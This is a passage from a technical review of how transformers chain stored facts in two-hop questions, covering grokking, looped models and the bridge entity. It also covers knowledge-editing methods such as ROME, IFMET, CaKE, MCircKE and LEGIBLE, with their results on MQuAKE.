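The directions of the vectors tracked the model's progress better. Early in training, a model might represent Lennon quite differently depending on which song led to him. As it learned to chain facts, its vectors for the same entity came to point in similar directions. The vectors from chained facts converged first, as accuracy on new combinations of those facts rose. The vectors from isolated facts aligned with them later, when the model began to use isolated facts as first hops.

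Ye and colleagues conclude that this clustering is necessary for chaining but not sufficient. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, since in larger models and on three-hop questions the clusters formed well before the model could answer. The evidence that it is necessary is mostly that clustering and chaining increased together.

Word order helps explain how an isolated fact can serve as a first hop. Attention doesn't reach later tokens, so the model computes the same vectors for "Imagine, performer" whether or not a second relation follows. Training on the single fact therefore shapes the vector that the two-hop question will use for its first hop, but it doesn't help the second hop in this way.

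### Four kinds of two-hop question

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, from August 2026, tests the two hops separately. It trains an eight-layer transformer on 38,000 chained facts, 2,000 isolated facts and 273,600 two-hop questions, the same kind of data that Wang and colleagues used.

To illustrate the four kinds of question, suppose the chained facts include the performer of "Imagine" and Lennon's spouse, while two other facts are isolated: Lennon performed "Jealous Guy", and he was born in Liverpool. None of the questions below appeared in training.

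| First fact | Second fact | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained | Chained | Spouse of the performer of "Imagine" (Ono) | 100% |
| Isolated | Chained | Spouse of the performer of "Jealous Guy" (Ono) | Over 80% |
| Chained | Isolated | Birthplace of the performer of "Imagine" (Liverpool) | Near 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Birthplace of the performer of "Jealous Guy" (Liverpool) | Near 0% |

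The first question combines two steps that the model was trained on in separate chains. One chain may have led from "Imagine" through Lennon to his record label, and another from a different song through Lennon to Ono. The second question starts from a song that was not in any training chain, but once "Jealous Guy" produces the usual vector for Lennon, the model can get from there to Ono.

The model fails on the third question even though it identifies Lennon as easily as it did in the first. It can recall that he was born in Liverpool when the prompt names him, but training never required it to recall his birthplace after identifying him internally. It fails on the fourth question at the same step, after a first step that training hadn't required either.

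To check whether the model treats vectors for the same entity as interchangeable, the researchers took the vector for Lennon from a different song's fact, inserted it at layer 5 and checked whether the answer stayed the same. An unchanged answer could also mean that the model ignores that position, so they also inserted random noise there, and accuracy dropped. Swaps between chained facts began to succeed as accuracy rose on the first kind of question. Swaps from isolated facts began to succeed later, as accuracy rose on the second kind.

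### Producing a fact and looking one up

Learning "Lennon, birthplace, Liverpool" doesn't prepare the model for the third question because training on that single fact doesn't train the upper layers to look up Lennon's birthplace. When the prompt names Lennon, the lower layers retrieve Liverpool by about layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In the two-hop question, the lower layers retrieve Lennon instead, so the upper layers have to look up his birthplace.

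Two tests are consistent with this account. For single facts, one linear map predicted the final vector almost perfectly from the vector at layer 5, but it was much less accurate on two-hop questions. Blocking attention to the previous token in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected accuracy on single facts, while blocking the link from the second relation to the first in those layers reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero. These results mainly show where the model does each lookup. They don't show that the upper layers would fail if they received the right input.

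To test that more directly, the researchers trained only layers 6 to 8 on the isolated facts, giving them the model's internal vectors for the entity and the relation instead of words. This extra training included no two-hop questions with isolated facts, yet accuracy on the third and fourth kinds of question improved substantially.

In another version, the upper four layers received ordinary word embeddings for all the facts after each round of training. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on the third kind of question, but it fell to about 6% on the second kind and reached only about 4% on the fourth. The model must have the fact in its upper layers, and the bridge must reach those layers in a form they can use.

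### Using the same layers twice

If f is the block of layers that a looped transformer reuses and $h^{(r)}$ is the residual stream after r passes, then

$$h^{(r+1)} = f\big(h^{(r)}\big)$$

The first pass can retrieve Lennon, and the second can use the same weights to retrieve Liverpool. A fact learned only in isolation can therefore serve as either hop, as long as the first pass represents Lennon in a form the second can use.

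*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tests this by giving the upper half of the model the same weights as the lower half. Sharing the weights raised the cosine similarity between the bridge vector at layer 5 and the same entity's vector at layer 1 from about zero to 0.81. The looped models could then answer all four kinds of question:

| First fact, second fact | Invented facts, GPT-style model | Real facts, GPT-style model | Real facts, Llama-style model |
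|---|---|---|---|
| Chained, chained | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Isolated, chained | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Chained, isolated | 97% | 79% | 74% |
| Isolated, isolated | 84% | 66% | 62% |

The real facts are natural-language statements from the Wikidata5M dataset and centre on 100 well-connected people. The researchers limited how often any one answer could appear for a given pair of relations, so guessing from the relations alone would score at most about 20%.

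The models were still trained from scratch on a small, unusually dense set of facts, with 7.2 two-hop questions for every chained fact. The paper cites a ratio of about 0.5 for a standard multi-hop dataset. It gives no matching scores for an ordinary transformer on the real facts, so the table doesn't show how much looping helped there.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compares looped and ordinary models using invented facts. With a single pass, a block of four layers never learned to combine isolated facts. With two passes it learned to do so after about 7,000 rounds of training, and with four passes after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as two passes, found the bridge entity but never completed the second hop. Since extra depth alone didn't help, the benefit came from reusing the weights.

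Looped models can also follow longer chains than they trained on. A model trained with eight passes on up to 12 hops could answer 19-hop questions when given more passes at test time. One model needed over 1.3 million training steps to master four hops, but at most a few thousand more for each additional hop. It also trained on a curriculum from short chains to long ones, so looping may not fully explain its results.

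Kohli and colleagues found that as the model kept looping, the right answer's lead over its closest competitor peaked and then shrank, a problem known as overthinking.

These experiments used tiny models and invented facts, so they can't show whether looping explains GPT-6 Astra's long chains.

### Where looping falls short

In the experiments above, the isolated facts were a small minority, and their entities usually appeared in some training chains too. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by adding a second group of 500 entities whose facts never appeared in any training chain. An ordinary looped model correctly answered 71.1% of the held-back questions about the first group and 8.3% of those about the second.

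The first pass worked in both groups, giving the right bridge entity a probability of nearly 1. But the vector that the second pass received had a cosine similarity with that entity's embedding of only 0.33 in the first group and 0.27 in the second, so it was quite different from the embeddings that the model had learned facts from.

Fu and colleagues corrected this without further training. Between the passes, they mixed the bridge vector h with the embedding of its most probable token, $e_b$:

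$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\mathrm{norm}(e_b)$$

With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second group rose to 25.9%. With α around 0.5, it was close to 100% on both groups. The model already had the facts and a way of looking them up, and it failed only because the bridge was in the wrong form. The fix resembles a very small-scale chain of thought, since the model re-reads the bridge as a word without writing it out.

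Their DiscoLoop architecture builds this step into training. Between passes, it adds an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by how probable each token is. It scored close to 100% on both groups of invented entities, and about 95% on the second group when the facts and questions were in English. Fu and colleagues also trained 440-million-parameter models on 20 billion tokens of web and mathematical text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven general benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for an ordinary looped model. Those benchmarks don't test the chaining of stored facts separately from other skills, so the small gain is weak evidence that DiscoLoop improves it.

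Even models with shared layers can fail to chain facts learned after the circuit has formed. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, taught 2,000 new facts to models of this kind that could already chain. The models could often use a new fact as the first hop straight away, but when the new fact came second, they found the right bridge and still failed.

He and colleagues also produced models that seemed to have grokked but hadn't formed the expected circuit, by adding training questions that used isolated facts only as second hops. Accuracy on questions joining two isolated facts eventually rose, as it does in grokking, but the bridge didn't appear in the middle layers when the models answered. These models later failed to chain new facts with old ones, so a late jump in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to go through the bridge.

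### Teaching the model to repeat the bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, made ordinary transformers answer new two-hop questions without looping. The training data contained single facts and examples in which each bridge entity maps to itself, such as "Lennon, Lennon", but no two-hop questions. The identity examples push the model to connect Lennon as an answer with Lennon as the subject of a question.

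With one possible first relation, the models answered nearly every new two-hop question. Accuracy fell as the number of first relations rose to nine.

*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a model needs such examples to answer two-hop questions. This doesn't hold for all training data, because Wang and colleagues' transformers learned to combine chained facts from two-hop questions instead.

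However, the method may not teach the model to take two steps. Lin and colleagues got the same effect in a one-layer model that only adds up a contribution from each word. In that model, the vector for "Imagine" becomes similar to the vector for Lennon and picks up his association with Ono. The model then answers by the direct route, although no training example linked the song to her. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model used the bridge, even if the source and answer never occur together in training. Research on two-hop questions commonly assumes that it does.

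### From small models to pretrained ones

Large pretrained models do chain many natural facts, especially when the bridge entity is a country. The small models' failures are therefore hard to explain unless pretraining provides something that the invented data lack.

Lin and colleagues suggest that ordinary text gives a model practice in copying. Such text constantly repeats and restates names, which could teach the model to connect an entity it has just retrieved with the same entity as an input.

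Ordinary text may also contain many chained facts, as defined above, because writers often use well-known facts as a step towards something else. Ye and colleagues found that their model learned to use a fact as a second hop sooner when it had appeared more often in that role. This could help explain why models handle countries so much better than years. Writers often move from a country to its capital or leader, but seldom from a year to the host of that year's Olympics. No study covered here has counted such uses in a real training corpus and compared the counts with a model's successes.

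The four-way pattern also fits Balesni and colleagues' finding that models could sometimes combine a new fact with an old second fact, but not with another new fact taught separately. With an old second fact, their models succeeded about 20% of the time, while the small model reached 80% or more on the corresponding kind of question, so an old second fact isn't enough by itself.

The small-model results may not apply directly to large language models. Grokking took more than a thousand passes through the same data, and developers don't train large models that way. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that natural text usually has too few chained facts to trigger grokking unless researchers add synthetic ones. They also cite a study of large-scale pretraining in which models grokked different groups of data at different times. A model might therefore learn to chain facts about countries long before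 facts about years, and its average score would hide the difference.

Most of the small models also read the song before the relations, which gives them the shared beginning that helps with the first hop, whereas English often puts the song last. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary transformer correctly answered about 40% of new questions worded like "Finley's teacher's wife" and about 20% of those worded like "the wife of the teacher of Finley".

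Making the models somewhat larger or starting from a pretrained one doesn't remove the need for data. Yao and colleagues found the same problem in pretrained GPT-2 and in models with up to 770 million parameters.

Looped models now exist at a more realistic scale. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes the Ouro family, whose 2.6-billion-parameter model was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. It scored 51.6% on MMLU with one pass, 74.6% with four (the most used in its training) and 72.2% with eight. In separate tests on invented biographies, looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping didn't let them memorise more. The developers attribute Ouro's gains to better use of stored knowledge. MMLU doesn't separate questions that require chaining facts from those that don't, so it can't show whether Ouro avoids the failure on second hops.

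Testing all four combinations of old and new first and second facts on a large pretrained model would be more informative. Balesni and colleagues have already tried a new first fact with an old second one. Based on the small models, an old first fact with a new second one should be much harder. A model could learn the new fact perfectly and still fail to combine it with the old one.

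## Why do edited facts fail to spread along the chain, and does editing the circuit help?

Suppose researchers change a model's weights so that it names Rishi Sunak instead of Boris Johnson as the British Prime Minister, then ask it who is married to the British Prime Minister. If the model finds the spouse by first identifying the Prime Minister, its answer should change from Carrie Johnson to Sunak's wife, Akshata Murty. It should keep giving the old answer if it has memorised a direct link from the office to Carrie Johnson. Knowledge editing is therefore a practical test of the circuit account. If the account is right, researchers should also be able to use it to find where in the model to make the change.

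Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) used this example in *MQuAKE* to introduce a benchmark of such questions. They found that edited models usually recall the new fact but rarely use it in a longer chain.

### How ROME writes the new fact

Meng and colleagues' ROME method adjusts one MLP layer's second weight matrix W so that the key k\* (the layer's average activations at the subject's last token) produces a new value v\*. Here the subject is the United Kingdom, and v\* makes the model complete "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Rishi Sunak". The search for v\* also penalises any change in how the model continues "United Kingdom is a", to preserve its general representation of the country.

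The adjustment also affects other inputs. If the activations at some position are k instead of k\*, the layer's output there changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where C records which activations are common in ordinary text. The fraction is 1 when k equals k\* and close to 0 when the two have little in common. A prompt that names the United Kingdom therefore triggers the edit. A prompt that asks about "the country where Big Ben stands" may not, because the United Kingdom is then a bridge entity. The model may represent it only above the edited layer, or in a form that doesn't match k\*. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, compare such edits to a gate that opens only for one representation of the entity.

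### The failure in numbers

To build MQuAKE, Zhong and colleagues took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata and kept those in which GPT-J could recall every fact. They then replaced one or more facts with invented ones. In one chain, WALL-E's creator changes from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, and the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, moves to Beijing. When asked which city is home to the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator, the edited model should now answer Beijing instead of Emeryville, where Pixar is based. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model passes if it answers any of them correctly.

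Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of these questions correctly. After editing with ROME, it recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions. Letting it write a chain of thought raised this to 19.9%, still about half its accuracy before editing.

Most later studies use a subset of 3,000 cases. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that edits from different cases contradicted each other when a model had access to all of them at once, which made 998 of the 3,000 answers wrong. Zhong and colleagues have since corrected the subset.

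Zhao and colleagues found a similar failure on the corrected subset. With ROME, GPT-2 XL scored 61.5% on single-hop questions and 12.5% on multi-hop ones. Models also fail many chains of facts they learned in pretraining, so editing doesn't account for the whole 49-point gap. Comparing GPT-J's 40.5% with its 7.4% gives a better idea of the damage from editing.

### It depends on which hop changes

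If a model resolves the first hop in lower layers and the second in higher ones, editing a low layer should help mainly with first hops, and editing a high layer with second hops. Results from three studies can be used to check this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, tested PMET, a method related to ROME that edits low layers. Yao and colleagues compared ROME with WISE, which adds new weights in a high layer. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, varied which of GPT-J's 28 layers ROME edited. The table shows two-hop accuracy.

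| Method and model | Edited layers | New fact is the first hop | New fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET, GPT-J | Low | 64.3% | 2.9% |
| ROME, GPT-J | Layer 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| ROME, GPT-J | Layer 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | Layer 5 | 16.7% | 7.8% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | Layer 5 | 10.6% | 8.3% |
| WISE, Llama 3 8B | High | 49.9% | 67.4% |
| WISE, Qwen2.5 7B | High | 8.3% | 33.6% |

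Every row fits the prediction, though ROME's difference on Qwen is small. However, the two columns measure slightly different things. When the new fact is the second hop, the correct answer is the word the edit trained the model to output. A model that outputs this word too readily will get some of these questions right without following the chain.

He and colleagues copied the same edit into six layers so that the new fact would be available wherever the model needed it. Average two-hop accuracy rose to 31.6%, from 16.1% with a single edit in layer 5. All of the gain came from questions where the new fact was the second hop, on which accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. Where the new fact was the first hop, accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

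The copies also damaged other knowledge. In the second-hop cases, accuracy on the unedited first hop fell from 74.9% to 50.1%. On a separate test of whether similar subjects keep their old facts, the score fell from 76.3 to 17.0. He and colleagues report that edited models tend to give the new answer whatever the question, so this tendency probably accounts for part of the improvement.

### The circuit in GPT-2 Large

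To find the components that such edits miss, Zhao and colleagues ran EAP-IG on the 36-layer GPT-2 Large, using 100 two-hop questions. EAP-IG estimates how much each connection contributes to an answer. The important components fell into three bands. Those in layers 0 to 10 were mostly MLP layers, which the researchers associate with retrieving single facts. The second band consisted of MLP layers around layers 17 to 22, and the third included both attention heads and MLPs in layers 29 to 35. ROME-style edits usually change only the lowest band.

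In the Crysis 2 chain, which runs from the game to its developer, Crytek, and then to the English language, the circuit for the full chain had components that the circuit for the second hop alone lacked, concentrated in the middle and upper layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret these as mechanisms that tracing a single hop misses. But the comparison leaves out the first hop, from Crysis 2 to Crytek, so some of the additional components may just retrieve that fact.

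They also corrupted the prompt and then restored attention heads one at a time. Of the model's 720 heads, 54 had an effect of at least 1% on the bridge entity or the answer. Fourteen mainly affected the bridge, nine mainly affected the answer, and 31 affected both. The median layer was 23 for the bridge heads and 31 for the answer heads, a difference that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

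The order fits a chain that resolves the bridge first, but most of the heads don't belong clearly to either step. Zhao and colleagues also measured effects on the bridge with a first-hop question, whose answer is the bridge, so a "bridge head" is one that helps the model name Crytek when asked for the developer of Crysis 2. The test doesn't show that the same head carries Crytek when the model has to go on to name the language.

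### Editing later layers as well

Zhang and colleagues proposed the most direct remedy, making the edit twice. They first applied the logit lens to GPT-J at the last token of two-hop prompts. The bridge was most readable in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the bridge in layers 17 to 19 made the answer less likely, while suppressing an unrelated word had no clear effect. They concluded that the model looks up the second fact in upper MLP layers, which ordinary edits leave unchanged.

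Their method, IFMET, works as follows for an edit that makes Hartford the capital of Spain:

1. It edits the lower MLP layers with PMET, using a prompt that names Spain.
2. It finds a fact that leads to Spain, such as that Barcelona is in Spain, and builds a two-hop prompt about the capital of the country where Barcelona is located.
3. It uses this prompt to find the output that would make the model answer "Hartford", and writes that output into the upper MLP layers.

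Without chain of thought, accuracy on the 3,000 MQuAKE cases rose from 11.2% with PMET to 23.0% with IFMET. Accuracy rose from 6.5% to 33.4% when the edited fact came late in the chain, but did not improve when the fact came in the middle.

Removing parts of the method tested the explanation more specifically. On a smaller set, PMET scored 15.9% and IFMET 28.4%. Editing the upper layers with the single-hop prompt gave 17.7%, and editing the lower layers with the two-hop prompt gave 15.1%. Neither change was enough alone, as one would expect if the upper layers look up the fact from an internal representation of Spain. However, Zhang and colleagues took the leading facts from MQuAKE itself, so some of the editing prompts may have resembled the test questions.

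In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to neurons. They edit both "value" neurons, which promote the answer, and "query" neurons, which activate the value neurons above them but promote no answer themselves. They report gains over PMET of 9.4% on GPT-J and 37.5% on Qwen3 8B. Leaving out the layers with value neurons reduced accuracy by 40.5%, compared with 16.5% for the layers with query neurons.

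### Training data shaped by the circuit

Yao and colleagues changed the training data instead of choosing layers. They first used Patchscopes to look for the bridge at the end of two-hop prompts in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and found it in 68% of the questions that the model answered correctly. The model failed some questions even though it could use the same bridge and second relation when it started from another source entity. The bridge was present in 60% of these failures but only 18% of the others. When it was present in those others, it first appeared at about layer 21, compared with layer 13 for correct answers.

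The results suggest two kinds of fault. In the first group, the bridge reaches the end of the prompt but is too weak to produce the answer. In the second, it mostly doesn't reach the end. Back-patching worked better for the first group, while copying the vector from the end of the first-hop phrase to the end of the prompt usually helped more for the second.

CaKE is a set of training exercises aimed at both faults. If the new fact is that a certain person is a citizen of Japan, the model trains on three kinds of text:

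- Plain statements of the fact in several wordings.
- Puzzles that describe what several people are wearing and then ask for the citizenship of the person in green. The model has to identify the person first, so it practises recalling the new fact as a second hop.
- Puzzles that place Japan on page 6 of a book and China on page 72, then ask on which page the person's country appears. Here the new fact is the first hop.

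The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, which keeps the answers to the test questions out of the training text. The training uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small addition to it:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

A and B are narrow matrices of rank r, and α scales the change. For a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix and r = 32, LoRA trains about 82,000 numbers instead of 1.6 million.

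On the corrected MQuAKE subset, Llama 3 8B scored 57.1% with CaKE, 24.6% with LoRA trained on the new fact alone, and 15.5% with ROME. It scored 36.5% with Yao and colleagues' own version of IFMET. In Llama 3 70B, CaKE's lead over plain LoRA was smaller, with scores of 63.3% and 50.2%.

### Training only the traced circuit

Zhao and colleagues' method, MCircKE, uses the circuit to decide which weights may change:

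1. It traces a circuit with EAP-IG, using a multi-hop prompt that joins the original facts of a test case and a matching prompt, written by ChatGPT, about a different subject.
2. It adds LoRA matrices to the attention projections and MLPs in this circuit and freezes everything else.
3. It trains these matrices on the new fact, stated as a single hop.

The results below are for the corrected MQuAKE subset. Each cell gives multi-hop accuracy, then single-hop accuracy.

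| Model | LoRA | ROME | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 24.1% / 48.9% | 15.0% / 53.0% | 35.0% / 71.7% | 50.4% / 64.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 25.6% / 52.9% | 12.5% / 61.5% | 40.5% / 76.7% | 49.0% / 73.9% |
| GPT-J | 9.8% / 47.6% | 23.2% / 52.5% | 56.3% / 85.3% | 59.3% / 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% / 35.9% | 39.0% / 85.8% | 35.4% / 84.5% | 46.2% / 87.9% |

MCircKE has the best multi-hop score on every model, but its lead over CaKE shrinks from 15 points on GPT-2 Large to 3 points on GPT-J. Even on GPT-2 Large, nearly all of the lead comes from shorter chains. MCircKE scores 67.9% on two-hop questions against CaKE's 37.0%, but on four-hop questions the scores are 41.5% and 40.4%.

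The comparison also favours MCircKE because it traces its circuit on the chain needed to answer the test question, although with the old facts. Someone updating a model in practice doesn't know which questions users will ask, and CaKE's exercises don't require this information.

The Qwen results are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. In Zhao and colleagues' test, ROME scored 39.0% and CaKE 35.4%. Yao and colleagues had reported 8.8% for ROME and 63.1% for CaKE on the same subset, using the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Differences in prompts, scoring or training settings must account for much of the discrepancy. These differences seem to matter more than the choice of method, so a lead of a few points in one study is weak evidence that a method is better.

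Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the choice of circuit matters, using 1,000 cases on GPT-2 Large:

| Trained part of the model | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges, as many as in the circuit | 26.4% | 15.1% |
| All MLP layers | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Everything | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| The traced circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |

The traced circuit did far better than random edges, but training the random edges barely taught the model the new fact. A model can't chain a fact it can't recall, so this control is weak evidence about chaining in particular. Comparing a model that trained only its MLPs with one that trained everything is more informative. Both learned the fact about equally well, but the one that could also change its attention heads was much better at using it. This supports the view that changing the weights that store a fact isn't enough if the routes that carry it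 stay the same.

Training only the traced circuit also worked better than training the whole model, even though the whole model includes that circuit. Zhao and colleagues suggest that freezing the other components protects the chain from unhelpful changes. The whole-model baseline may also have had poor settings, since training all of a model's weights on one fact should let it recall that fact more than 61% of the time.

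### When the new fact is only the bridge

In the question about the Prime Minister's spouse, the edit teaches the model to say "Sunak", but the right answer is "Akshata Murty". In many MQuAKE questions, however, the edited word is itself the answer. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, from November 2026, counts 241 such questions among 300 two-hop test cases for Qwen2.5 7B. After ordinary fine-tuning, three models answer 81–89% of these questions correctly, so a model can score well overall even if it fails to chain facts.

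The study therefore scored 213 questions per model where the new fact was only the bridge. The first column shows how often each unedited model answered the same chains with its original facts.

| Model | Original facts | Fine-tuning | CaKE | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30% | 27% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 30% | 34% | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52% | 30% | 31% | 63% |

CaKE's exercises made no clear difference here, although the page-number puzzles were meant to teach this skill. The models trained with CaKE or ordinary fine-tuning gave the new bridge as the answer in 25–56% of their errors, which is like answering "Sunak" when asked for Sunak's wife.

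The second hop still worked. When the researcher replaced the vector at the bridge position with the unedited model's representation of the new entity, accuracy in Qwen2.5 rose from 21–28% to 54–55% for every earlier method tested this way. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. Fine-tuning had taught the models to output the new entity without putting it where the second hop could use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found a similar problem in small transformers, whose upper layers had learned to output a fact but not to reason from it.

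LEGIBLE, the method in the last column, corrects the bridge directly. Besides training the model to state the new fact, it penalises the distance between two vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

In the Sunak example, d would be the phrase "the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom", and $h_t(d)$ would be the edited model's vector at the phrase's last token in layer t. The target $e_t(o)$ is the unedited model's vector for Sunak in the sentence "This is about Rishi Sunak". A second penalty keeps the vectors for a few other countries' leaders from changing. The training includes no multi-hop questions.

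The target matters more than the additional training. With everything else the same, pulling the bridge towards the vector that makes the model output the new name gave only 22–23%, and pulling it towards an unrelated entity gave 15–23%. LEGIBLE also helped on Balesni and colleagues' benchmark, which combines invented facts with natural ones. Llama 3 8B scored 17% with fine-tuning, 49% with LEGIBLE, and 67% when the question named the bridge.

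Even when Qwen2.5 already knew both facts in a chain, rewriting the first one with LEGIBLE raised accuracy from 75% to 89%. Fine-tuning on the same text lowered accuracy to 57%. Some ordinary failures of latent reasoning may therefore occur because the model represents the bridge entity in the wrong form.

### Does better editing confirm the circuit?

MCircKE's success shows that its circuits are useful places to train, but it doesn't establish that they carry out the chain. Hase and colleagues had already found that the layer where a fact seems to be stored hardly predicts where an edit works best. Sun and colleagues also got much of their gain from training the attention heads that their analysis had ranked lowest.

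After first-hop edits with MCircKE, the new bridge entity's median rank rose from 1,072 to 34 in a logit-lens reading of GPT-2 Large's final layer. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has integrated the fact into its reasoning. But a final-layer reading mostly shows what the model is likely to output, and the fine-tuned models in the bridge-only test also tended to output the new bridge entity when they should have used it to find the answer. No one has reported MCircKE's score on bridge-only questions.

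IFMET's ablations are good evidence that the second lookup depends on upper MLP layers, because the researchers predicted in advance which combination of prompt and depth would work. LEGIBLE supports the role of the bridge entity, but it doesn't depend on a list of specific heads and MLPs, since it trains LoRA matrices in every layer and needs only a rough idea of where the second hop reads its input.

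Edits can also reveal chains that a shortcut filter would miss. Yao and colleagues took questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly even without the first relation in the prompt, which usually suggests a memorised direct link from source to answer. When they edited the first fact, the answer changed to match the new bridge in about 65% of cases. A memorised link alone would have kept producing the old answer, so in those cases the model had probably filled in the missing relation and followed the chain.

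A circuit of the same size from an unrelated two-hop question would be a fairer control for MCircKE than random edges. Zhao and colleagues found that the circuits for 200 different cases overlapped much more than expected by chance. If the unrelated circuit worked as well as the traced one, the method's success would come from components that help with factual questions in general, rather than from finding the circuit for a particular chain.
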